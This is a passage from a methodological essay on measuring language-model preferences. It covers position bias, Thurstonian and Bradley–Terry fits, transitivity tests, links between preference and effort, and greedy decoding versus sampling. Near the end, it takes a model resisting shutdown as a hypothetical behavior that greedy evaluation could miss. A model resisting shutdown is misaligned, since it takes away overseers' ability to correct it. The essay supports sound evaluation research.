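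Temperature is guaranteed to preserve rankings only when the choice is the first token. If the model writes something first, temperature also affects that text. Suppose the model begins 60% of its replies with "Practically" and chooses the kayak in 40% of those. It begins the other 40% with "Honestly" and chooses the kayak in 80% of those. At temperature 1, it picks the kayak in 56% of all replies. At temperature 0.25, it begins 84% of its replies with "Practically" and chooses the kayak in only 16% of those. The kayak's overall share falls to 30%, so it is no longer the preferred outcome, even though the logits have not changed.

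## Indifference, position bias and mixed orderings behind split answers

If a model picks the kayak over the horse in 50% of samples, counting both orders of the options, it may value the two outcomes equally. Its answers could also be unrelated to the question, or it could have a firm preference in every sample that varies between samples.

### Three ways to reach 50%

| What the model does | Picks the kayak when it is A | Picks the kayak when it is B | Average |
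|---|---|---|---|
| Answers at random | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always says "A" | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Ranks the kayak first in half its runs and the horse first in the rest | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The researcher can identify the model that always says "A" by comparing the two orders in the data already collected. The other two models look the same on this question however many samples the researcher collects, so the researcher has to ask about more outcomes to tell them apart.

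Suppose the list also includes a raft, which the model always ranks below the kayak, and a pony, which it always ranks below the horse. The model might value the kayak and the horse equally, and the raft and the pony equally. It might be unable to compare boats with animals, and pick at random when it has to choose between them. Or it might switch between two firm rankings, one with both boats on top and one with both animals on top.

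| Result | Equal values | Can't compare boats with animals | Two firm rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the kayak over the raft | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Picks the kayak over the horse | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Picks the raft over the pony | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Picks the kayak over the pony | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Asked "kayak or horse?" and "raft or pony?" in one run, picks two boats or two animals | 50% | 50% | 100% |

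*Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) retells an example credited to L. J. Savage. A child can't decide between a bicycle and a pony. A second bicycle, which has a bell, is clearly better than the first, but the child still hesitates between it and the pony. If the child had valued the first bicycle and the pony equally, the child would choose the bicycle with the bell over the pony.

The last row requires two answers from the same run. A researcher can get them by putting both questions in one prompt, but the model may then match its second answer to its first. A model that answers immediately with a single token can't switch rankings between runs of the same prompt, because its logits are the same each time.

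Position can strongly affect a model's choices. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalyzes 27 runs in which models chose between texts such as product descriptions and film summaries. Across the runs, order decided the choice for 8% to 84% of items, with a median of 40%. Llama 3.1 70B picked the first text 92% of the time in one run, and GPT-3.5 picked the second 89% of the time in another. When GPT-3.5 made the same set of comparisons twice in one day, it chose the first text 11% of the time in one run and 49% in the other.

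### Thurstone and Bradley–Terry models

Mazeika and colleagues treated variation in a model's answers as noise around one set of values. They tested 23 models on 500 outcomes, from receiving a kayak to a 10% fall in global poverty. Since 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, they asked about only some of the pairs. They started with a random selection, then repeatedly added pairs of outcomes that had close estimated values and had appeared in few comparisons. They usually got 20 answers per pair by sampling ten times in each order at temperature 1.

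They converted the counts into values with a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, who proposed it in 1927. It is a random utility model with normally distributed noise. Each outcome has an average value μ and a standard deviation σ, and the probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²))

where Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. Φ(0) is 50%, and Φ(1) is 84%.

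Suppose the kayak has a mean of 1 and the horse a mean of 0, both with a standard deviation of 1. The model then picks the kayak 76% of the time. If the horse's standard deviation rises to 3 and the means stay the same, the figure falls to 62%. An even split can come from equal means, but a lot of noise can also produce a nearly even split when the means differ.

The Bradley–Terry model is simpler. Each outcome has a single score θ, and

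P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ(x) − θ(y))))

This is the softmax formula for two options, so it corresponds to the Gumbel noise described earlier, with the same amount of noise for every outcome. The usual version of Thurstone's model also assumes equal noise, but his original proposal allowed it to differ (Cattelan, 2012, *Models for Paired Comparison Data*). Mazeika and colleagues estimated a separate σ for each outcome.

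Both models can also treat "no preference" as a separate answer. Cattelan uses a survey of 303 students in Vienna who chose between foreign universities. Between London and Paris, 186 chose London, 91 chose Paris and 26 had no preference. A Thurstonian model with a third category estimates the probabilities as 61%, 28% and 11%. The third category distinguishes someone who doesn't care from someone who is equally likely to pick either, which a forced choice between A and B can't do.

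The Thurstonian model predicted held-out choices more accurately for larger language models. Mazeika and colleagues also looked for cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. In the largest models, the probability of a cycle among three randomly selected outcomes was below 1%. If each choice were a coin toss, it would be 25%, because two of the eight possible sets of answers form a cycle. Most of the variation in the largest models is therefore compatible with one overall ranking.

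### Whether "always A" means indifference

Even the most capable models in the study sometimes gave the same letter in both orders. When neither outcome was a clear favorite, GPT-4o tended to answer "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet "B". Mazeika and colleagues argue that the models have learned to express indifference this way when the prompt forces a choice. They give GPT-4o's answers about money and a car as an example.

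| Choice | Answer with the money as A | Answer with the car as A |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 or a car | B (car) | A (car) |
| $3,000 or a car | A (money) | A (car) |
| $10,000 or a car | A (money) | B (money) |

GPT-4o's answers depend on the amount of money. On this interpretation, it answers "A" at $3,000 because it values the two offers about equally.

The second piece of evidence is that, for a wide range of language models, the Thurstonian model predicted held-out choices better when it was fitted with averaging over the two orders than without. Averaging turns "always A" into a 50–50 split. Mazeika and colleagues consider the improvement strong evidence that the repeated letter represents indifference.

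Position bias alone would produce both results. Suppose whichever option is labeled A gets a logit bonus of 5, and the money's logit advantage over the car before the bonus is −9 at $1,000, 1 at $3,000 and 9 at $10,000. The model then gives the answers in the table at least 98% of the time. At $3,000 it would take the money 73% of the time without the bonus, but averaging the percentages from the two orders gives 51%, which makes a real preference look like indifference.

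The improved fit doesn't show which explanation is right either. The Thurstonian model has no term for position, so without averaging it attributes every win to the outcomes' values, including wins that came from being listed as A. Averaging reduces this error whether the language model outputs "A" to express indifference or because of a fixed bias.

A better test would keep the two orders separate and add a position term to the formula. Cattelan describes the same approach for home advantage in sports. If the bonus for "A" is equally large for all pairs, it's a general bias. If it appears only when the outcomes have similar values, the indifference explanation becomes more plausible. For a downloadable model that answers immediately, the researcher can calculate the bonus directly. It is the average of the log-odds of "A" over "B" in the two orders:

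bonus = (log-odds of "A" with the money first + log-odds of "A" with the car first) / 2

The money's advantage has opposite signs in the two orders, so it cancels.

Buchanan and Foster provide some evidence for a general position bias. In their portfolio experiment, position shifted the logits even when one portfolio was better on both return and risk, so indifference does not explain the shift. A fixed bonus for one position would also explain why position mainly reversed close choices. The experiment covered only one subject, and these logits came from downloadable models rather than GPT-4o.

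Another test is to vary the amount of money in small steps. If GPT-4o were exactly indifferent between $3,000 and a car, it should choose $3,100 over the car, just as the bell should have decided the child's choice. If it kept answering "A" from $2,000 to $6,000, exact indifference couldn't explain it. The model might have a position bias, or it might find money and cars hard to compare. The published example includes only three amounts, so it doesn't show how wide the range is.

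### When the same letter stops appearing

Another problem for the indifference explanation is that the same model can repeat a letter in both option orders under one setup and choose between the outcomes under another. In *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, Won, Jang and Kim (2026) tested nine models on 18 Korean-language dilemmas with no correct answer. They collected 20 answers for each order of the options and called a dilemma position-locked if the most common letter was the same in both orders.

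On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered "B" all 40 times, for a score of exactly 50%. Claude Fable 5 changed its letter when the order changed and chose the same side 93% of the time. In total, Opus was locked onto one letter on 11 dilemmas, Claude Sonnet 5 on nine and DeepSeek V4 Flash on all 18.

Random answers also produce some apparent locks. With 20 answers in each order, a model equally likely to pick either letter has an 18% chance of a tie and a 41% chance of a majority for each letter. It therefore gives the same majority letter in both orders 34% of the time, or on about six of 18 dilemmas. Sonnet's nine locks could be due to chance, but the results for Opus and DeepSeek are harder to explain that way.

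Won and colleagues then tested these three models through different software and with reasoning turned on. The commitment score is 0 if the model splits its answers evenly on every dilemma and 1 if it always takes the same side in each one.

| Model and setup | Dilemmas locked | Commitment score |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, subscription client | 61% | 0.34 |
| Opus 4.8, API | 39% | 0.66 |
| Opus 4.8, API with reasoning | 22% | 0.64 |
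| Sonnet 5, subscription client | 50% | 0.48 |
| Sonnet 5, API | 28% | 0.79 |
| Sonnet 5, API with reasoning | 17% | 0.67 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, restricted client | 100% | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, API with reasoning | 22% | 0.63 |

A locked dilemma adds almost nothing to the commitment score, so a model with many locks looks neutral. Opus's score nearly doubled when the researchers changed the software, with reasoning off both times. Even at the highest effort setting, Opus reasoned on only 18% of prompts.

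The original locks may still have reflected a lack of preference, because reasoning could create a preference that the model didn't have before. Won and colleagues don't treat the later scores as the models' true values. The score also excludes the 10% of API questions that Opus refused to answer. But a researcher who took the repeated letter as indifference would have reached a conclusion that held only for one way of accessing the model. Won and colleagues recommend publishing the share of locked items alongside any score averaged over both orders.

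### Testing for a single ranking

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) propose in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* that many split answers come from a model switching between rankings. They first test whether a single ranking with random noise could produce the answers. The test uses stochastic transitivity, which extends the idea of a consistent ranking to choices that vary.

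Suppose a model picks x over y 60% of the time and y over z 80% of the time. There are three common requirements for how often it should pick x over z.

| Requirement | General rule for x over z | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | At least 50% | At least 50% |
| Moderate | More than the smaller of the two percentages, unless all three are equal | More than 60% |
| Strong | At least the larger of the two percentages | At least 80% |

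Anything that meets the strong requirement also meets the other two. Weak transitivity rules out majority cycles, where each outcome in a circle is chosen over the next more than half the time.

The Bradley–Terry model always meets the strong requirement. The score gap between x and z equals the gap between x and y plus the gap between y and z. If neither of these is negative, their sum is at least as large as either, and a larger gap means a higher probability. The same argument works for a Thurstonian model with equal noise.

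People and animals often violate strong transitivity while satisfying moderate transitivity. He and Natenzon describe an experiment by Tversky and Russo in which prison inmates picked the larger of two rectangles. Two rectangles had equal areas but different shapes, and the inmates chose each half the time. A third was slightly larger than both. The inmates identified it 85% of the time against the rectangle with a similar shape, but only 67% of the time against the other, where strong transitivity requires at least 85%. The areas have one correct order, so the violation occurs because some pairs are harder to compare than others.

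Chawla and colleagues tested seven downloadable models on four tasks, each with 50 items and 1,225 pairs. The models had to choose the funnier joke, the person a self-driving car should sacrifice, the city with more people or the isotope with the longer half-life. The researchers used four wordings, both orders, randomly selected letters as labels and each model's default temperature. Reasoning models reasoned before answering.

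For each set of three items, they calculated how far the answers fell short of strong transitivity, then averaged the shortfalls. They compared this average with those from 1,000 simulated data sets based on a single ranking. In the simulations, the chance of choosing one item over another depended only on the difference between their average win rates. The average shortfall was significantly larger in the real answers than in the simulations for nearly every model and task.

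To rule out effects of wording and order, the researchers repeated the test separately for each of the eight combinations of the two. The excess remained in all 27 model-task pairs for which they reported this control. The typical excess ranged from 0.02 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations to 9.2 points for OLMo 3 7B on the car dilemmas.

Fixing the order doesn't rule out position bias, however. Each fixed-order test put the item with the lower number in the data set first in every pair, or second in every pair. Suppose items 1, 2 and 3 have scores of 0, 1.5 and 3, and the first option gets a bonus of 2. With the lower number first, the model picks 1 over 2 and 2 over 3, each 62% of the time, but picks 3 over 1 73% of the time. These choices form a cycle, even though the model has a single ranking and a fixed position bias.

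Averaging over both orders removes this cycle. The model then picks 3 over 2 and 2 over 1, each 67% of the time, and 86% of the time it picks 3 over 1, which meets the strong requirement. The main analysis by Chawla and colleagues combined both orders, so a fixed position bias can't explain its result. But it also combined four wordings, and the model might have ranked the options differently under each one. A test that kept the wording fixed and averaged over both orders would avoid both problems.

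Letter labels may be another source of error. In the published procedure, the program drew two letters for each pair of items and used them for all wordings and both orders. If a model favored some letters over others, that preference could bias the results in different directions for different pairs. The paper describes a control for letters, but its analysis focuses on wording and order.

### A mixture of rankings

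Chawla and colleagues then fitted a model with up to five sets of Bradley–Terry scores. Before each answer, it randomly selects one set, which they call a component. It then either tosses a fair coin or chooses according to the scores in that set. The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Σ π(k) × [α(k)/2 + (1 − α(k)) × S(θ(x,k) − θ(y,k))]

The sum runs over the components k. The weight π(k) is the chance of selecting component k, α(k) is the chance that the answer is then a coin toss, and S is the Bradley–Terry formula applied to the difference in scores. The sum therefore allows for both random answers and several rankings.

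The researchers summarized the weights with an effective number of components, exp(−Σ π(k) × log π(k)). Two components with equal weights count as 2, while weights of 90% and 10% count as 1.38. An asterisk in the table marks a fit that converged poorly, so its estimates aren't reliable.

| Model | Car dilemmas | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64* | 2.99 |
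| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49* | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97* | 1.00 | 1.11 |

Four of the 28 fits converged poorly, and eight had only one component. The number of components doesn't follow a simple pattern. Gemma 4 has one component on the car dilemmas and about three on jokes, while Gemma 3 has about two on the dilemmas and one on jokes.

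The component counts also don't match the violations of strong transitivity. On half-lives, OLMo 3 had the largest excess of the six models in the fixed-order control, at 7.7 percentage points, but only one component. DeepSeek-R1 had an excess of 2.1 points and about four components. The position bias in the fixed-order tests may explain some of this difference. Either way, a large violation doesn't show that a model has several rankings.

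### Unequal noise with one ranking

A more general problem with the inference is that even a single ranking can violate strong transitivity if some outcomes are noisier than others. For example, suppose X, Y and Z have means of 2, 1 and 0.9, and standard deviations of 0.1, 0.1 and 10.

| Comparison | Difference in means | Combined standard deviation | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| X over Y | 1.0 | 0.14 | 1.00 |
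| Y over Z | 0.1 | 10.00 | 0.50 |
| X over Z | 1.1 | 10.00 | 0.54 |

Strong transitivity requires the last probability to be about 1.00. The model falls 46 percentage points short, even though it has a single ranking (X, then Y, then Z), because Z is so noisy that comparisons with it are close to 50/50.

Chawla and colleagues write that all random utility models satisfy strong transitivity, and they say their test covers the Thurstonian model used by Mazeika and colleagues. The claim about transitivity is correct when the noise is independent and has the same distribution for every item, but it doesn't apply to this Thurstonian model, which has a separate standard deviation for each outcome. The test can therefore reject Bradley–Terry without rejecting the Thurstonian model.

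One example in the mixture paper looks like unequal noise. Denver is the 19th largest city in the United States. DeepSeek-R1's main component ranks it 41st out of 50, while two other components, with a combined weight of 41%, rank it third. Chawla and colleagues describe this as structured confusion about particular cities. A Thurstonian model could represent much the same behavior with one ranking and a large standard deviation for Denver.

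Unequal noise can't produce a majority cycle, though. In the Thurstonian formula, the probability of choosing the first outcome is above 50% exactly when that outcome has the higher mean, whatever the standard deviations, so majority choices follow the order of the means. He and Natenzon show that this kind of model also meets the moderate requirement.

Chawla and colleagues report an apparent cycle for GPT-OSS 20B. The model chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favored sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. If these majorities aren't due to sampling error, no Thurstonian model with independent noise can explain them. But this is one selected example from the 19,600 possible sets of three among 50 items, so it doesn't show how common such cycles are. The table of controls has no figures for weak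 transitivity. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (2026) provides a way to test it across a whole data set.

Chawla and colleagues also tested prediction by repeatedly holding out a fifth of the pairs and predicting them from the rest. The mixture of rankings usually matched or beat both ordinary Bradley–Terry and a version with coin tosses. They didn't test a Thurstonian model with unequal noise, so the results don't show that several rankings predict better than one ranking with some noisy items.

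Extra components are also weak evidence of separate rankings when they barely improve predictions. On jokes and city populations, the mixture improved predictions little or not at all, and the paper describes the fits as close to having a single component. Yet its table shows nearly five components for OLMo 3 on populations and at least three for two models on jokes.

In tests on simulated data, the researchers generated answers from known mixtures and usually recovered the original scores, though less well with five components. The procedure can therefore find a mixture when there is one, but the tests don't show how many components it would report for one ranking with unequal noise.

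Groups of outcomes that move up and down together, like the boats and animals, would be stronger evidence for several rankings. Suppose a model picks the kayak over the raft and the horse over the pony at least 99% of the time. In a Thurstonian model with independent noise, it would have to pick either the kayak over the pony or the horse over the raft at least 87% of the time. The gaps in those two comparisons add up to the same total as the gaps between kayak and raft and between horse and pony, so they can't both be small. Switching evenly between two firm rankings would give 50% for both. Even 50% for both wouldn't rule out that the model picks at random between boats and animals.

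The clearest example of such groups in the mixture paper is in people's answers to the car dilemmas. One component, with a weight of 59%, favors saving children and pregnant women, while another, with 26%, favors saving doctors and executives at their expense. A mixture is unsurprising here because different people hold different values. Gemma 4 has a single component that resembles the larger human one. Gemma 3 has two main components, but neither fits these descriptions, and one favors saving pregnant women but sacrificing children in strollers.

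Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish several rankings from noise correlated across items, and that they have no independent evidence for the components. They suggest looking for different themes in the models' reasoning. For a reasoning model such as DeepSeek-R1, researchers could check whether runs that favor Denver contain different claims about its population from runs that don't. Qwen 2.5 14B isn't a reasoning model, so it probably writes little before its answer. Its 4.48 components on half-lives are more likely to reflect fixed probabilities for each prompt than a ranking that changes from run to run.

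## Whether answer frequencies predict effort and task choice

If answer frequencies measure how strongly a model prefers an outcome, they should also predict its behavior outside the A-or-B questions, such as how well it works to get that outcome or what it gives up for it. More A-or-B answers can show how well a ranking fits the model's choices, but they can't test this prediction.

### What would count as passing

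Suppose a model picks a kayak over a horse in 95% of samples, over a raft in 80% and over a bicycle in 60%. The log-odds are 2.94, 1.39 and 0.41. A researcher then asks the model to write essays and offers one of these items as the prize for a good one. If the frequencies measure strength of preference, offering the kayak instead of the horse should improve the essays most, and offering it instead of the bicycle should improve them least.

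Answer frequencies are evidence of how strong a model's preferences are only if larger gaps in frequency go with larger differences in essay quality. The relation needn't be a straight line, because essays can only get so good. Better essays about kayaks than about horses would show only that the model's ranking carries over to its work, and the researcher could have found the ranking without measuring frequencies.

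A researcher who finds no relation also has to show that the experiment could have detected one. Noise in either measurement hides a real relation, according to a standard formula from psychology:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the gaps × reliability of the effort measure)

Reliability is the correlation between two separate measurements of the same thing. If two measures each have a reliability of 0.5, a perfect relation between them shows up as a correlation of only 0.5. It also helps to include a change that ought to affect the work, such as a direct request to try harder.

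### Offering a preferred outcome as a prize

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, ran an experiment of this kind on seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. The models first chose between outcomes in four domains: saving people of different religions, saving people of different nationalities, saving animals of different species, and political policies. The 28 Thurstonian fits, one for each model and domain, correctly predicted 88.9% to 100% of held-out choices.

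Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents and translations from Chinese. The prompt said that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if judges picked the piece as the best. The outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one version and from the bottom third in the other. Three other language models compared the two pieces without seeing the outcomes. More than half of the 8,400 comparisons ended in a tie, and the win rates below exclude ties.

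| Comparison | Win rate of the first version | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Plea for effort against no plea | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The models wrote no better for outcomes they ranked highly, with no statistically significant difference in any of the 28 combinations of model and task. The plea for effort improved the writing in 25 of the 28, so the models could write better and the judges could detect the improvement. Turning on reasoning for the essays didn't change the result.

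Zhou and Ackerman also tested whether the high-ranked side won more often when the gap in fitted value was larger. The win rate rose by 0.7 percentage points per unit of value, with a confidence interval from −1.8 to 3.2. Since the gaps ranged from 0.31 to 4.23 units, the best estimate is a rise of less than 3 points from the smallest gap to the largest, although the interval allows for a rise of about 12. When the researchers sorted the comparisons into ten groups by gap size, the group with the largest gaps had the highest win rate, 57.3%, but the rate didn't rise steadily across the groups.

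However, these gaps were fitted to the model's choices, not measured from answer frequencies. The researchers collected the choices at temperature 0, with the options in both orders, and used temperature 1 only for the writing. If a model's answers never vary and all follow one ranking, they show the order of the outcomes but not the distances between them, so the sizes of the gaps depend heavily on the fitting procedure. A fit can predict held-out choices accurately and still get the distances wrong. The study is good evidence that a high rank doesn't work as an incentive on these tasks, but weaker evidence about answer frequencies. A direct test would sample each choice many times at temperature 1 and use the resulting log-odds as the gaps.

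### Making the model do what it picks

A model may treat a hypothetical outcome differently from a choice about its own next task. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between two tasks and then start on the one they chose. In one experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer, most of them real questions from Quora. In another, they chose between professional tasks from GDPval, a benchmark that covers 44 occupations. To save money, the researchers cut off the GDPval replies after 300 tokens, but they didn't tell the models this when the models chose.

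In these two experiments, the models answered at temperature 1 and saw each pair once, in a random order, so no single pair has an answer frequency. The researchers instead fitted a Bradley–Terry model with a term for position bias and used it to estimate a choice probability for every pair. They defined preference strength as the average distance of these probabilities from 50%. A language model with an estimated 90–10 split on every pair would score 0.4.

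Strength rose with capability, with a correlation of 0.51 on the Quora questions and 0.55 on the GDPval tasks. More capable models also had fewer cycles. The correlation between capability and the log probability of a cycle was −0.67 on Quora. The evidence was weaker on GDPval, where the correlation was only −0.25 and not statistically significant once the researchers excluded models with strong position biases.

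These results don't show that strength predicts anything, since the strength scores come from the same choices. The two findings also overlap, because with one answer per pair, the fitted preferences are stronger when the answers agree more closely with a single ranking. A model with fewer cycles will therefore tend to get a higher strength score. Capable models might also have larger logits for the same differences in value, as some models did in the portfolio experiment.

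A third experiment was better suited to finding a graded relation. The models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task, such as converting 5 or 10 temperatures, and then did the version they chose. The sizes went up to 80 against 160, with 30 trials at each size. Some tasks were tedious, such as sorting words, and others were creative, such as writing crossword clues. Models usually chose the shorter version more often for tedious tasks than for creative ones. This difference was larger in more capable models among the nine that always reason (a correlation of 0.83), but the trend was weaker and not significant among the nine that didn't reason. Each model's score averages over task sizes, so it doesn't show whether the model's aversion grows with the amount of tedious work.

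Wang and colleagues didn't grade the work, so they couldn't test whether models do better on tasks they strongly prefer. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) compared models' choices and work with their self-rated motivation. Five models rated their motivation for various tasks from 0 to 100 and, in other sessions, chose between the tasks in 1,500 pairs. The larger the difference in ratings, the more likely a model was to choose the task it had rated higher.

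This graded relation also appears when the choices are sorted by consistency. When a model picked the same task in two repetitions, it had rated that task 12 points higher on average, but when it switched, the ratings didn't differ significantly. Two samples give a very coarse answer frequency, but here it was related to the ratings, which were measured separately from the choice.

The link with effort is harder to interpret. Ratings given before a task had an average correlation of 0.31 with the effort in the response, as judged by another language model, and 0.18 with the response's length. These correlations were calculated across different tasks, including some that models rated low because they were repetitive or impossible, such as counting to a billion. A poor response to such a task doesn't show that the model made less effort than it could have. Zhou and Ackerman avoided this problem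 by keeping the task the same and changing only the prize.

### Paying to follow a preference

A model with a stronger preference should give up more to satisfy it, so the amount it gives up is another measure of strength. Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, asked three Claude models what they would like to talk about, using three prompts 100 times each at temperature 1. They then wrote 20 letters on each model's favorite topics, such as consciousness, and put them in one room of a virtual environment. Three other rooms contained coding problems, repetitive tasks and criticism of the model. The models moved between the rooms and chose letters to read, in ten sessions per condition, again at temperature 1.

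The free condition had no coins. In the cost condition, a model had 200 coins and paid 20 to enter the room with its favorite topics and 2 to enter the room with criticism. In the reward condition, it earned 2 coins for entering the favorite room and 20 for entering the one with criticism. The table shows the share of letters that each model read from the favorite room. An even split across rooms would give 25%. The last figure for Sonnet 3.7 is calculated from the average number of letters read.

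| Model | Free | Cost | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 42% | 36% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55% | 28% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 26% | 27% | 19% |

In the free condition, stated interests predicted the behavior of Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 but not Sonnet 3.7. The researchers tested only the direction of preferences and didn't check whether a model read more about the topics it named more often.

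The results with coins don't support treating a model's share without coins as a measure of how strong its preference is. Sonnet 4 had the larger share without coins, but its share fell by about half in both coin conditions, while Opus 4's fell by about a fifth or less. This comparison is rough because the two models may have valued coins differently, and Sonnet 4 often got stuck in loops when rooms cost money.

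Tagliabue and Dung argue that even a 25% share suggests a strong preference when the favorite room costs ten times as much as the cheapest one. But the coins had no stated use, and the budget covered ten visits to the favorite room, though one visit was enough to read every letter there. The coin rules also started only after a model had read four letters. In the cost condition, Sonnet 4 usually started in its favorite room and read an average of 3.8 letters there, so it may have read many of them before the rules took effect.

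The reward condition had a similar problem. Models earned coins for entering a room, not for reading, and some went in and out of the room with criticism without opening any letters. A better test would charge for each letter, give the coins a use and try several prices for letters on the favorite topics. Researchers could then compare the price at which a model switched to other letters with its answer frequencies.

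### Noise or a suppressed preference

There are two main explanations for why a large gap in forced choices might not affect a model's work. One is that the frequencies don't reliably measure how strong a preference is. The rankings in Zhou and Ackerman's study predicted held-out choices well, so they weren't random, but the sizes of the gaps could still come from the wording, the scale of the logits or the fitting procedure. The other explanation is that a preference applies only to the kind of question used to measure it. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models gave more weight to a partner's payoff and to the environment in standard preference questions than in strategic games.

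The other explanation is that the preference is real but the model's training keeps it from affecting the work. Developers want an assistant to do good work regardless of who benefits. The results for harmful outcomes show that consequences can affect the quality of a model's writing, which is evidence against the idea that training blocks all such effects. But developers also train models not to assist with harm, so training could suppress some influences and encourage others.

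Behavior that training may constrain less than essay quality could help separate the explanations. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to send money to various recipients with a tool that always failed, and counted the attempts. The number of attempts correlated with how much a model said it liked a donation to that recipient, at 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. This graded relation between stated liking and a form of effort makes the suppression explanation more plausible. However, the researchers measured liking with ratings from 0 to 100 instead of answer frequencies, and the lowest correlation could be due to chance because there were fewer than 20 recipients.

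Researchers can also check whether a preference reappears when a model has less chance to correct for it. Betley and colleagues asked models to pick at random between two leisure activities for a group of friends. Across 100 activities, GPT-5.5's ratings correlated at 0.82 with how often it picked each one, and a coin-flipping tool reduced the correlation to 0.14. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 favored activities they had rated highly at lower reasoning settings, but not at the maximum setting. We would expect this if the models had a preference and needed enough reasoning to keep it out of their answers. This explanation fits the essays less well. Zhou and Ackerman found no effect of the prize even with reasoning off, so if those models suppress a preference, they don't need written reasoning to do it.

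Comparing a model before and after it is trained to work impartially would be a more direct test. If training suppresses the preference, the earlier version should write better when the prize is an outcome it strongly prefers, and the improvement should grow with the strength of the preference. If neither version shows this pattern, the noise explanation becomes more likely, provided that both write better when urged to try harder.

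Measuring a model's internal activity could also help. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) identified a pattern in this activity, which they call a preference vector. They could control which of two tasks the model chose by adding the vector to the tokens describing one task and subtracting it from those describing the other. Researchers could measure the same pattern while a model writes for a prize. If the pattern were stronger for more preferred prizes but the writing didn't improve, that would be evidence for suppression. If the pattern didn't vary with the prize, that would suggest the preference doesn't extend beyond the forced choice.

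## What greedy decoding and single samples do to reported rates

Studies of model preferences often report a rate, such as how often a model favors its own survival across many questions. For the same model and questions, greedy decoding can give a rate of 100% when sampling gives 60%, or produce no cases when sampling produces 20.

### Two rates from the same probabilities

Suppose a model answers each of N questions with a single token, A or B, and let p(q) be its probability of answering A to question q at temperature 1. Then

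sampled rate = Σ p(q) / N

greedy rate = (number of questions with p(q) above one half) / N

The sampled rate is the average that repeated sampling approaches. Greedy decoding turns each p(q) into 0 or 1 before averaging, so a narrow majority counts as much as a near-certainty.

| Questions | Probability of A | Greedy rate | Sampled rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 questions | 60% on each | 100% | 60% |
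| 1,000 questions | 2% on each | 0% | 2% |
| 100 questions | 55% on 60 of them, 5% on the other 40 | 60% | 35% |

If a model has a 60% chance of picking A on each of 100 questions, a study using greedy decoding would report that it always picks A, although it picks B in two out of five samples. If the chance is 2% on each of 1,000 questions, the greedy study would find no cases of A. Drawing one sample per question would yield about 20, with about a 2 in a billion chance of yielding none. If A means resisting shutdown, the greedy study would miss the behavior it was designed to detect. In the mixed case, the two methods differ on which answer the model picks more often.

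The greedy rate is the right one for predicting what users will see at temperature 0, but it is a poor guide to what they will see at higher temperatures. Nobody can convert it into a sampled rate afterwards, because the greedy answers don't include the probabilities.

Greedy decoding also distorts comparisons between prompts. Sun and Zhang give the example of a model choosing between two diaper brands, Pampers and Huggies, before and after a price cut for Pampers. If the cut raises the probability of choosing Pampers from 0.49 to 0.51, the greedy answer changes from Huggies to Pampers. If the cut raises it from 0.01 to 0.49, the greedy answer is still Huggies, although the effect on the probability is 24 times as large.

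### When greedy text gives the less common answer

If a model writes something before it chooses, its greedy answer may not be the one it gives most often when sampled.

| Opening | Probability | Answer that follows |
|---|---|---|
| "Personally" | 0.40 | A |
| "Overall" | 0.35 | B |
| "Honestly" | 0.25 | B |

Greedy decoding starts with "Personally" and ends with A, but the model picks B in 60% of samples.

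*Beyond Tokens*, a 2026 survey of decoding methods, describes a related weakness of greedy search, which can miss a highly probable word that comes after a less probable one. But a more thorough search wouldn't help in this example. If each opening leads to one fixed reply, the reply that starts with "Personally" is the most probable complete text, and it still gives the less common answer. The researcher can see that B is more probable only by adding up the probabilities of all the replies that choose it.

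*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) argues on similar grounds that looking for the most probable text is the wrong goal, since it treats every pair of different texts as equally different, so two replies that both choose B count as competing answers. Sampling avoids this problem because a decoder that draws each token in proportion to its probability given the earlier tokens also draws whole replies in proportion to their probabilities. The share of replies choosing B therefore approaches 60% as the number of samples grows.

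### One sample per question

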